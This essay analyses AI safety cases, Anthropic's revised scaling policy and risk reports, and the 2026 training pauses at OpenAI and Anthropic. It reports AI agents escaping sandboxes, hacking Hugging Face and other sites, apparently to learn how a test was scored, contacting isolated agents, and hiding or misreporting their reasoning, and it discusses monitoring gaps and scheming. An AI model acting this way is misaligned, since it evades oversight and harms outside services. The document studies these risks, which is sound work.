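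### Pressure on the company's own judgment

Karnofsky thought the threat of a pause was already distorting Anthropic's work. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have to stop or slow down alone, which he thought would badly damage it and do the public little good. He described enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wished it were not in that position.

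The old policy also made planning harder. The safeguards for the higher thresholds were so demanding that staff could either pursue long shots or make small improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon. Karnofsky thinks targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and he credits the old policy with one such success. Anthropic's researchers prioritized the weapons filters largely because the policy demanded them, and getting the filters to work required help from many teams that had other things to do.

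He also noticed that writing things down changed behaviour. Anthropic published a report explaining why its new safeguards were adequate. When someone later proposed weakening a filter or exempting a customer, colleagues would point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This happened without any threat to stop development, which is some evidence that a published report can influence a company even when it can't block a release.

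A critic could accept all of this and draw the opposite conclusion, that if a company can't measure its models honestly when the result might hurt the company, somebody else should do the measuring. Mowshowitz passes on a version of this argument, that Anthropic's distrust of its own measurements means voluntary self-governance has failed, though he credits the company with noticing the problem. The new policy also leaves some of the pressure in place, because a "high" rating would still alarm customers and regulators, and Anthropic would need more people's approval to continue.

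### The rewrite

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that the total danger depends on every developer, so if one company paused, the least careful ones could take the lead.

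Karnofsky says that the old policy combined three jobs that the new one separates. The new policy recommends what the whole industry should do to keep risk low. It requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that the company will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. It also requires Risk Reports. Anthropic still wants something like safety cases for the industry. Karnofsky says that if governments asked him what rules would make the risk low, he would recommend a system modelled on drug approval, in which developers have to argue that their models are safe.

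In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic cut safeguards it had promised for later models but did not remove any existing ones.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, most recently on 8 July. Several of the changes concern the threshold for automated AI research. The February version set it at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic now considers it crossed if its models could replace all of its researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress. Doubling is a demanding test, because if AI normally improved by the equivalent of nine times more computing power each year, it would have to improve by the equivalent of about 81 times more in a year.

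In July Anthropic added that steady progress does not count toward the threshold, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI. Suppose that chip shortages halved the normal pace of progress and AI then doubled it again. Progress would be back at its normal pace, and the threshold would not be crossed unless models could also replace the staff. Anthropic excludes such cases because it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and there would be none here. But AI would be doing a great deal of the research, and a misaligned model would have many chances to sabotage it.

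### What a risk report has to contain

A report covers every model Anthropic has released. It also covers internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports, and any that Anthropic uses for large-scale research without human involvement. If the company finds between reports that an internal model is significantly riskier than anything it has analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The table lists what goes into a full report.

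| Part | What Anthropic has to explain |
|---|---|
| Threat models | Which catastrophes it examined and why. These must include known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research |
| Evidence | How each model did in tests of its capabilities and alignment |
| Mitigations | Which safeguards are in place and how well they work |
| Absolute risk | How much risk remains with those safeguards, and whether Anthropic meets its own recommendations for the industry |
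| Benefits | Whether the benefits justify the risk, and why |
| Past decisions | How safeguards have changed or lapsed since the last report, which internal models it started using, and which goals it missed |
| Plans | How it will continue to monitor and reduce the risks |

Absolute risk is the risk that Anthropic's models pose, while marginal risk is the risk they add given that other companies' models exist. If two companies each sell a model that would help the same terrorist group build the same weapon, withdrawing only one of the models would change nothing. Each model has a marginal risk of zero, even though the group still gets its weapon. The policy therefore requires Anthropic to admit when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if their marginal risk is small.

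Anthropic may still rely on marginal risk to justify going ahead. If it does so and concludes that the absolute risk from the industry is high, it has to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It also has to set out the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and push for regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose Anthropic's directors. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. These extra duties have presumably not applied yet, since Anthropic has not rated any of its risks above "low".

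Anthropic must arrange an outside review of a report if the Trust asks for one. Otherwise, it must do so only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out so much that a safety researcher could not judge whether the conclusions were right. A report with no important cuts therefore needs no outside review unless the Trust requests it, no matter how capable the model is. Outsiders could check the reasoning in such a report, but they would have to trust the company's test results.

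The policy has fairly strict rules about who may review a report. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there, and their organisation can't depend entirely on AI companies for its income. They get the nearly complete text and have 30 days to comment in public. They may criticise the company freely as long as they don't disclose confidential information. But Anthropic doesn't have to wait for the review before it acts, or change its plans if the reviewer disagrees.

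Karnofsky says that Anthropic wants regular outside reviews but was reluctant to promise them. An unreasonable reviewer could do a lot of damage, because Anthropic could not easily rebut claims about confidential material in public. Suitable reviewers are also scarce, partly because many Anthropic employees have friends at the non-profits that might do the work and could become major donors to them. The Trust gained the power to demand a review and approve the reviewer only in April. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not demanded one by August.

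### How the ratings have moved

Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic kept rating the risk from misalignment as "very low". Bowman and colleagues added that the risk was not fully negligible, and Anthropic used nearly the same words for Opus 4.6 in February. In April, Anthropic described the risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. It had seen the model misbehave to finish difficult tasks. In June, the system card for Mythos 5 listed the risk as "low" in its summary but "very low" in the main text. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low".

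On 14 August Anthropic raised the rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents and was not slowing development broadly. The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic was less confident in it because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

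The terms "very low" and "low" have no published probabilities attached to them. If "very low" meant 0.1% and "low" meant 1%, the risk from Anthropic's models in the August report would have exceeded Greenblatt's limit. If they meant one in a million and one in 100,000, the risk would still be far below it. Readers can tell whether the risk is rising or falling, but not whether it is acceptable by their own standards.

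The August report divides misalignment into three types: known problems; unknown problems that are pervasive, meaning that they affect a wide range of situations; and unknown problems that appear only in particular contexts. The risk from each type is

P(it exists) × expected harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

and the total risk is the sum of the three. Suppose there were a 10% chance that a model had an unknown problem of the context-dependent type, that such a problem would lead to catastrophe one time in ten without safeguards, and that safeguards would stop 80% of the harm. This would add 0.2 percentage points, most of Greenblatt's allowance. Anthropic does not put numbers like these into the formula. It argues in words that each type contributes little, and it is less confident about context-dependent problems than about pervasive ones.

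Taken at face value, the argument led to a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. This is consistent with Ord and colleagues' recommendation that readers allow for the chance that an argument is wrong. Many of the argument's steps also share a weak point. Anthropic acknowledges that if its models do have strong covert capabilities, several of the other claims fail as well.

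### Disagreements with the August report

Mowshowitz agrees with the rating but not with much of the reasoning. He doubts that safeguards would stop a pervasive problem nobody knew about, because the problem would already have got past the company's checks. He finds the evidence about context-dependent problems thin and says it is mostly Anthropic's past experience. Anthropic also lists eight ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of its successors or copying itself to outside computers, and treats ruling these out as roughly equivalent to ruling out catastrophe. Mowshowitz objects that dealing with these eight is weak evidence about dangers the company didn't think of.

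His best example concerns monitoring. Anthropic argues that it would notice serious misbehavior by its models because it automatically checks records of what they do. Yet a set of its own tests had accidentally given models internet access 141,006 times, and in three cases a model hacked a real website. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its old tests after the trouble at OpenAI.

The August report also appears to define the danger more narrowly than Anthropic's February report on Opus 4.6, which counted innocent mistakes that a model might make in a high-stakes setting. According to Mowshowitz, the August report leaves such mistakes out. He thinks this is backwards after the Hugging Face break-in, in which much of the harm was a side effect of what the agents were trying to do. The change in definition means that the two ratings are not strictly comparable, and that the risk on the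 February definition may have risen by more than the change from "very low" to "low" suggests.

The report's most important disclosure may be that some contractor traffic bypassed the weapons filters from May 2025 to April 2026, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. This was almost the whole period in which Anthropic cited the filters as its main success. A safety case that relied on the filters would have been wrong for those eleven months, as was any earlier risk rating that assumed they were always on. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic changed its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after the discovery, but to no higher than "low".

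Anthropic disclosed other embarrassing facts. It had repeatedly let its training reward or penalise what models wrote in their chains of thought, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. It had once run unrestricted, unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. It also revealed Model 2, which it uses internally and does not plan to release. On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

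Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the new reports and says he was wrong. He thinks Anthropic revealed a lot it did not have to, and the report left him moderately more optimistic overall. This somewhat supports Karnofsky's prediction that people would be more honest when a bad result no longer forced the company to stop. It is hard to tell how much the policy change contributed, since there was no comparable report under the old rules.

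### Criticism of the change

Many critics consider the rewrite a broken promise. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always been free to change the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not follow. He accepts that the company is responsible for giving people the impression of a firmer commitment. He also disputes that it can change the policy whenever it likes, since this revision took a year after he began pushing for it in February 2025. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting the impression earlier, but they never thought the company was likely to pause.

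Mowshowitz mainly objects that nothing in the new policy can block the release of a finished model. Anthropic promises to make a good argument, then judges that argument itself. He thinks a company can always convince itself that its argument is good if the release is important enough. Karnofsky answers that nobody yet understands these risks well enough to write rules that would bind a company indifferent to safety. He expects the policy to work through employees who take it seriously and outsiders who compare different companies' reports.

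Comparing risk reports can embarrass a company that writes a careless one, but it puts less pressure on a company that writes a careful one, concludes that the risk is high and releases the model anyway. Williams and Freund think such a report would alarm the public less than a pause would, and that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They still prefer the new policy because they think the realistic alternative was a promise Anthropic would have abandoned once it became expensive to keep.

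They also object that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version. The Trust's new powers and some internal checks partly address this. At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can raise concerns anonymously. But these employees would be questioning their own employer's decisions, and the July revision reduced their number, since the full report previously went to all staff with regular clearance. A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions are right.

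### Whether others have followed

When Williams and Freund wrote in March 2026, no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Eleven companies had adopted safety policies similar to Anthropic's original one, and they worried that some would copy the weaker promises without the reports. Other developers may still record much of the same information, because California's law and the European Union's code of practice call for broadly similar reports.

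By contrast, OpenAI began requiring safety cases for much of its research later that year, but outsiders have not been able to read them. Anthropic publishes its reasoning at great length, but can go ahead even if it concludes that the risk is high.

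## Whether a developer would wait until it had a case

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has promised to wait if it cannot make a high-assurance safety case for a very capable model. Greenblatt thinks no leading company will wait, mainly because of competition.

1. The wait would last many years, because closing the gaps in alignment and security would take that long. This is a prediction.
2. A company that stopped for so long would no longer be a frontier developer, unless something stopped its competitors too. This is also a prediction.
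3. A company notably more careful than its competitors should usually keep going, because it can use its own powerful models to reduce the danger from theirs. This is a recommendation.
4. The leaders of careful companies will agree with that recommendation, and the leaders of less careful ones will reason in much the same way, if they consider stopping at all. This is a prediction about what people will believe, whether or not they are right.

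Even if the recommendation is wrong and a careful company ought to stop, the forecast that it will carry on could still be right. To doubt the forecast, someone would need a reason to think that company leaders will reject the recommendation, or that the wait would be short enough for a company to survive.

The length of the wait depends on what the safety case lacks. If a developer lacked only secure weights, and the SL5 Task Force had met its goal of making SL5 reachable within six months of a decision, the wait might last half a year. Nobody can give a similar estimate for ruling out scheming, so a developer that stopped for that reason would not know whether the wait would last two years or twenty.

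Waiting several years would use up any lead a company is likely to have. The best American models are only about half a year ahead of the best Chinese ones, so an American company that paused for four years while others continued would end up about three and a half years behind. Greenblatt expects that, because of competition, even careful companies will accept only short delays and will spend only a small or moderate share of their resources on safety the rest of the time.

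He doubts that evidence of high risk would do much to change this. If a company believed that its work carried a 5% chance of existential catastrophe each year, or almost 19% over four years, he thinks it would probably continue, though some companies would publicise any clear evidence of danger. If the risk looked more like 50%, he expects that at least some would stop and concentrate on convincing everyone else. But it might take extreme evidence to persuade a company's leaders and staff that the risk was persistently that high. His example is a company whose earlier models had tried to escape, whose next model was clearly far beyond human ability, and which had no plausible remedy in sight.

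A company that wanted to wait could make it harder to change its mind later by saying publicly what sort of safety case it required and asking its employees to hold it to that. No company had done this by January 2025, which Greenblatt took as some evidence that none would make such a costly pause. OpenAI's rule for models at the Critical threshold for automating AI research has since come closest, though OpenAI would decide for itself when to resume.

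### Why people rarely say this

Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research and Greenblatt's colleague, thinks that AI safety researchers pay far too much attention to scenarios in which companies accept serious cost and inconvenience. His explanation is that employees of AI companies have a reason not to say how little delay their employers would tolerate, since an accurate answer would make the company look reckless. Safety researchers outside the companies have a reason not to discuss a future in which companies take only precautions that require little money or effort, since doing so may make that future seem more acceptable. Some also hope that asking for a great deal will make a smaller request look reasonable.

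Shlegeris thinks that, as a result, many people in the field badly misjudge what companies will do, and that safety cases get too much attention given how likely companies are to produce them. This explanation is hard to test, since some researchers may study demanding methods simply because they think easier ones won't work. There are also exceptions to the silence, such as Karnofsky, who wrote in February 2026, while working at Anthropic, that he did not believe any frontier company would unilaterally pause or significantly slow development because of a policy like Anthropic's.

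### Karnofsky's version

Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, says that a voluntary pause was never one of the main goals. METR's first post on the subject allowed that a developer might in some circumstances carry on instead of pausing, if it thought that other companies' work posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including campaigning hard for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

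He now thinks this plan relied on tests revealing danger more clearly than they do, and on politicians being more willing than they are to assume that AI is dangerous until proven safe. If a company used the exception today, he would expect the public to show little alarm and other developers to learn mostly that they could drop a safety promise once it became inconvenient.

Greenblatt's main reason for a careful company to continue is the good it could do with its models. Karnofsky puts more weight on how little a pause would achieve. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. For that reason, he doesn't think today's industry fits the prisoner's dilemma that some people see in the race, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. Companies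 in that position would gain from promises they could trust. He also expects that a company pausing without clear evidence of danger would seem to be crying wolf.

He objects to promising a pause in advance, but he does not rule one out. He would not want Anthropic to press on with high-risk models if an industry-wide slowdown looked possible, and he can imagine circumstances in which pausing unilaterally would be the best way to raise the alarm.

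Anthropic's policy is now close to this view. The company promises to delay when it has a clear lead over its competitors, but makes no such promise otherwise. Its older policy let it lower its safeguards if a careless rival was catching up.

A company that will delay only while it is ahead cannot delay for longer than its lead. With a six-month lead, Anthropic could wait for perhaps five months, which might be enough time to fix a faulty filter but not to solve a problem that would take years. The promise is weakest when the race is close. If two careful companies are level, neither has to wait, even if both would like to. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has a clear lead.

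### Objections to carrying on

Any company can argue that it should stay in the race to limit the damage from its rivals, and if five developers all act on that argument, none of them slows down. Greenblatt recommends staying in only for companies notably more careful than their rivals. He predicts that careless companies will reason similarly, but he does not say that they should. Still, a careless company that wants to continue can justify it with the same reason a careful company would give.

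Nobody has the numbers needed to tell whether a careful company does more good by continuing than by stopping. Suppose a careless rival would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if the careful company stopped, and the careful company's own models would add an independent risk of 5% if it continued. Continuing would then make the world safer only if it brought the rival's risk below about 15.8%. If the company's safety research cut the rival's risk to 12%, the total risk would be 16.4%, and continuing would be the better choice even though the company's own risk was twenty times Greenblatt's limit. But the company's presence might also make the rival hurry. If the rival's risk fell only to 17% as a result, the total would be about 21%, and the careful company should have stopped.

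The careful company would also be relying on models it could not show to be safe. If those models were scheming, they might sabotage the research meant to protect everyone from the rival's models. In that case the company would have added risk of its own without reducing the risk from other developers.

Leaders are also poor judges of whether their company is more careful than its competitors. Greenblatt expects them to be more optimistic than he is about how responsibly their company will behave, because they run it. If the leaders of three competing companies each believe theirs is the most careful, at least two are wrong.

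A company's past caution may not show whether it would wait for a safety case either. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Four days later OpenAI announced it was pausing some of its work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes this as something of a role reversal, because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public.

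Another objection is that a halt might create more political will than Karnofsky expects. Politicians can easily doubt a company that warns about its products while selling them, but a warning that costs the company money is harder to dismiss. Greenblatt doubts that this signal would have enough effect to justify a halt. Karnofsky's worry about crying wolf is a good reply while the danger is hypothetical, but it is less convincing after an accident everyone can see.

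OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came after accidents, and it later called for common limits on all developers. This gives the objection some support, but the effect of the pauses is hard to separate from that of the accidents. Some of the political effort also began before OpenAI announced its first training pause in August. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed an open letter in July asking the US government to pace AI development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

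### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 some of OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI did not name the other four, according to Fortune (2026). METR, which investigated the break-in, reported that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. Astra was not involved. OpenAI then reviewed its models' activity more broadly and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

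OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work over the following months.

| Company | What it stopped | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | After the July break-in, until it had reviewed each job |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
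| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved by 28 September |

The August pause was partial. OpenAI put its largest run on hold but continued smaller-scale training and tests to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) nevertheless describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of that cost will continue for as long as the safeguards do, because OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Over a year,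 that is about what the work itself uses in 73 days, so monitoring may eventually cost OpenAI more than the pause did.

Anthropic paused only its higher-risk training environments. It also built a system that blocks any action that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit a test environment. The system then ends the task and alerts a person, Fortune (2026) reports.

OpenAI's September pause was broader. One of its research models had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident, stopped training its most capable models, and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents used unknown software flaws and badly configured services to get out of their sandboxes, spread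 to other machines and connect to the live internet. They also contacted agents that OpenAI had isolated them from.

OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October. It said its agents had found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. In a pilot review earlier that year, METR and Redwood Research had found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

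OpenAI could end the September pause within days because it was waiting for repairs that engineers knew how to make. Nobody knows which repairs would rule out scheming. Seven weeks after restarting, OpenAI still could not fully rely on alignment during training. If its models had been capable enough to pose an existential risk, Greenblatt's standard would have required the pause to continue.

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up releasing a model it had already built. OpenAI says it holds back such models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. But GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so OpenAI went without a new flagship for weeks rather than years. A developer can also keep using a model it doesn't release.

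### How much the pauses prove

These events contradict the strongest version of the competitive argument, that competition keeps any company from stopping unless its rivals stop too. OpenAI paused in August although Anthropic had just said it did not need to. A written policy also played a part, since OpenAI halted many Astra jobs after deciding on 7 August that the model might be Critical. Karnofsky had doubted that any company would slow down significantly because of such a policy.

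Whether Greenblatt was wrong depends on what counts as significant. OpenAI paused training twice, for a total of 25 days, which is less than 2% of a four-year wait. It still released Astra in September and another version in November. Greenblatt's forecast is about the choice between waiting and remaining a frontier developer, which OpenAI never had to make.

Both pauses also followed visible failures, which made pausing more useful to the company. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused in August. OpenAI had already lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other people who had led safety or alignment work. A short pause may therefore help a frontier developer compete by keeping the good researchers it needs. A pause of several years would probably lose that benefit, since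 many researchers would leave to build AI elsewhere.

Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner welcomed the August pause. She argued that "pacing" means companies should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delay for a fixed period. If the standard is a high-assurance case, that could take many years. Freedman thought the length of OpenAI's efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it was to verify alignment. Market pressure favours a short wait, but verifying alignment could take a very long time.

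The evidence against Greenblatt's view would be much stronger if a company held back a model that had passed its tests, with no recent accident to explain the delay, while a competitor overtook it. The company would then be giving up its lead because its evidence of safety was too weak, not because it had to repair a system that had already failed.

### Employees who want training to stop

One of Greenblatt's reasons for expecting companies to continue is now out of date. In January 2025 he wrote that few of them had publicly and officially suggested that it might ever be good to slow down for safety. In September 2026 Pachocki wrote in an essay that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped and expected that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. Altman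 reposted the essay and called it important. But a company could scale more slowly and still be far from waiting for a safety case.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates and said that researchers had found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models, some of which hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely.

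These accounts do not show how many employees hold each view, but several employees told Mills they thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers said they feared executives would choose profits over safety. The sources are anonymous, which is consistent with Shlegeris's claim that employees have reasons not to make their companies look reckless.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and said it had delayed a recent model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, to allow for more security. That is more evidence that Anthropic will accept some delay, but the spokesperson did not promise to wait until the company could show that a model was safe.

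Staff and outside researchers have also discussed keeping future frontier models inside the companies. This would make it harder for the public to misuse the models, but it would not meet Greenblatt's standard, because his forecast also covers companies that build and use TEDAI without selling it. A company that kept its best model internal could still sell narrower products to businesses and scientists, and use that model to develop the next one. It could stay at the frontier and continue training without a safety case.

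## What an incomplete safety argument is worth

Developers that will not wait for a high-assurance safety case could still write weaker ones. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how they would use the results. If a company would release its model whatever a safety review found, the review cannot improve that decision.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. Releasing the model gains 5 if it is safe and loses 100 if it is dangerous, while holding it back gives 0. The developer can write a partial safety case, which 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones would pass. All of these numbers are invented. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

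(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 2.4%

and if it fails, the chance rises to about 47%. With these payoffs, releasing is better than holding back only if the chance of danger is below 5/105, or about 4.8%. The developer should therefore release the model after a pass. Without the case, it should have held the model back.

| What the developer does | Average result |
|---|---|
| Never releases | 0 |
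| Releases only after a pass | +2.05 |
| Releases regardless, with or without a case | −5.5 |
| Releases regardless, but adds a safeguard after a fail | −1.8 |

The last row assumes that the safeguard costs 2 and prevents half of the disasters. A partial safety case can therefore help even a developer that refuses to withhold any model, as long as the developer would respond to a bad result in some other way, such as by adding the safeguard.

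The value of the case also depends on the developer's initial estimate. With the payoffs above, a developer whose estimate is below about 0.6% should release the model even after a fail, and one whose estimate is above about 18% should hold it back even after a pass. The result should affect the decision only if the estimate is between those two figures.

A developer that accepted Greenblatt's 0.25% bar would not release the model after a pass either, because the chance of danger would still be 2.4%, about ten times that. Three passes on fully independent cases of this quality would lower the chance to about 0.12%, but independent arguments about the same model are hard to find.

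### When development goes ahead anyway

Greenblatt expects most companies to proceed anyway. He thinks writing safety cases for a looser bar, such as 5%, would then have much the same effect as analysing the risk, and that risk analysis is often the better way to think about the technical work. It can show what would reduce the risk most, even if the total risk is far above any acceptable bar.

He worries that some researchers are building tests whose good results could support a safety case but whose bad results would change nobody's behaviour. For example, a very strict test might pass only 10% of safe models and 0.1% of dangerous ones. If a model starts with a 10% chance of being dangerous, a pass lowers that to about 0.11%, which meets Greenblatt's bar. A fail raises it only to 11%, which would alarm nobody, and about 91% of models would fail. With the payoffs above, releasing only after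 a pass is worth 0.44, about a fifth of what the weaker case is worth.

Greenblatt would rather have tests that could produce evidence of danger clear enough to convince people who did not run the tests. He also values tests that show which safeguards work best. He accepts that some decision-makers might benefit from a risk assessment too complicated to persuade anyone else.

He thinks researchers should mostly plan for a "rushed reasonable developer" or a "rushed unreasonable developer" if timelines are short. His colleague Shlegeris defines both in *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) and contrasts them with a developer cautious enough to make safety cases. Shlegeris imagines that this developer would want less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in their first year of use, and less than 5% even if a model tries hard to defeat the safeguards.

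A rushed reasonable developer cares about the dangers of its models but is in too much of a hurry to make a high-assurance safety case. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* gives the example of a company that thinks it would be disastrous if a competitor one year behind caught up. The company has to weigh the danger from its own models against the danger of moving too slowly. Evidence about scheming would help it even if it never wrote a safety case, because it could accept more delay if scheming looked likely and spend its limited safety budget on whatever reduced the risk most for the cost.

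For the unreasonable developer, Shlegeris imagines ten employees who worry about misalignment at a company where most people don't. They might have 3% of the company's computing power, and they can't do anything that makes their colleagues' work harder. He thinks they could still reduce the risk substantially, partly by collecting concrete evidence of danger to win more support. A reader drawing on experience at Google replied that almost no useful safety measure leaves everyone else's work unaffected, and that the ten would more likely get 0.3% of the computing power.

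Pressure from regulators, the public or its own staff might make an unreasonable company do more, but not necessarily the right things. Redwood Research points out that the company will try to satisfy those people, who may not know which measures matter. According to the post, AI companies will probably impose something like a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year. If a law required them to show that the risk was below some acceptable level, Shlegeris would almost certainly think the resulting assessments were wrong.

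### How a written goal changed Anthropic's work

Karnofsky credits Anthropic's old safety policy with making its models much harder to jailbreak, or trick into giving answers they are supposed to refuse. The policy led researchers to prioritise the weapons filters.

Building the filters was only part of the job. Engineers had to fit them into the systems that serve customers, keep them fast and cheap to run, and update those systems whenever the filters changed. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, decide whom to exempt, and make sure that partners selling the models on other platforms ran the same protections. Many of these people had their own opinions about what was dangerous. Because the goal was public and the company's leaders supported it, one officer could follow all of these decisions and press each team to do its part. Karnofsky thinks that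 without the policy or something very like it, only some teams would have made the effort, and the defences would have been weak.

Much of this came from having a target, which a company can set without writing a safety case. But Karnofsky also worked on the report that defended the new safeguards, and says writing it showed the company its biggest weaknesses and which parts of its argument mattered most. This is the benefit that supporters of partial safety cases expect.

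This is one insider's account, there is no similar company without a policy to compare against, and Karnofsky is unsure whether these particular defences deserved so much effort. The same policy's security goal worked less well. Some employees thought it required protection against skilled colleagues with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required much less, and he believes Anthropic could probably have met that lower standard without one of its main new measures, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. A safety case might have exposed this disagreement earlier, because the people writing it would have had to state which attackers they were claiming to stop.

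### Starting with a rough version

Before he joined Anthropic full-time, Karnofsky (2024) made a more general argument for incomplete work in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He recommends that companies treat safety policies as they treat their products, by releasing an early version, finding its flaws and improving it. He thinks that developing mature methods through research alone could easily take decades. AI developers face a much wider and vaguer set of dangers than engineers who assess a nuclear plant, who can concentrate on a short list of accidents that would damage the reactor core. Developers also may not be able to measure some dangers until models that pose them already exist.

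He therefore asks critics not to dwell on the lack of rigour in early policies. They could instead ask how often a company revises its policy, and whether it lists the important open questions and eventually answers them. Outsiders could judge a series of partial safety cases in the same way. If the same gap appeared in three cases in a row, they would have a specific complaint.

Releasing early versions of a product works well because the company finds out when a bad one annoys users. A bad safety argument may produce no such feedback. Anthropic's weapons filters did not cover some contractor traffic for eleven months, and the company learned of this only later. Joshua Clymer, lead author of the 2024 framework for AI safety cases, argues that developers cannot be wrong many times about the danger of training systems capable of taking over.

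### What researchers think of the work

Clymer was one of two experts who replied in 2025 to an email asking researchers in the field how useful safety cases were. He thinks developers could already provide high assurance that their models will not help people make weapons. His evidence is that skilled contractors had spent thousands of hours attacking Anthropic's safeguards and found jailbreaks hard to discover. Anthropic could also watch black markets for jailbreaks sold by criminals. This is a reasonable argument about jailbreaks, but neither the attacks nor the monitoring would have revealed the contractor traffic that bypassed the filters altogether.

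Clymer did not expect developers to reach high assurance for dramatically superhuman AI within five years. But he thought that a couple of years of careful research might make them more than 90%, or even more than 95%, confident that it was safe. They would start with an AI that they had good reason to trust on a limited range of research problems. That AI would help develop a more capable one and check that it was safe, the second would do the same for a third, and so on. The risk would accumulate with each handover. If each of ten handovers had a 1% chance of going wrong, the chain would have almost a 10% chance of failing. Even 95% confidence leaves a 5% risk, which is 20 times Greenblatt's threshold. Clymer acknowledges that many people would disagree with him.

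Despite this optimism, Clymer does not recommend making safety cases a priority. He thinks publishing them takes more work than it is worth, and that most people who want to help would do more good through ordinary alignment research or by raising awareness. For now he prefers risk reports, because their purpose is to disclose the risks companies see rather than to persuade everyone that their models are safe. The other expert, who replied anonymously, thought safety cases probably should be a priority, because developers who want to release models that may be dangerous should have to explain why they think doing so is safe.

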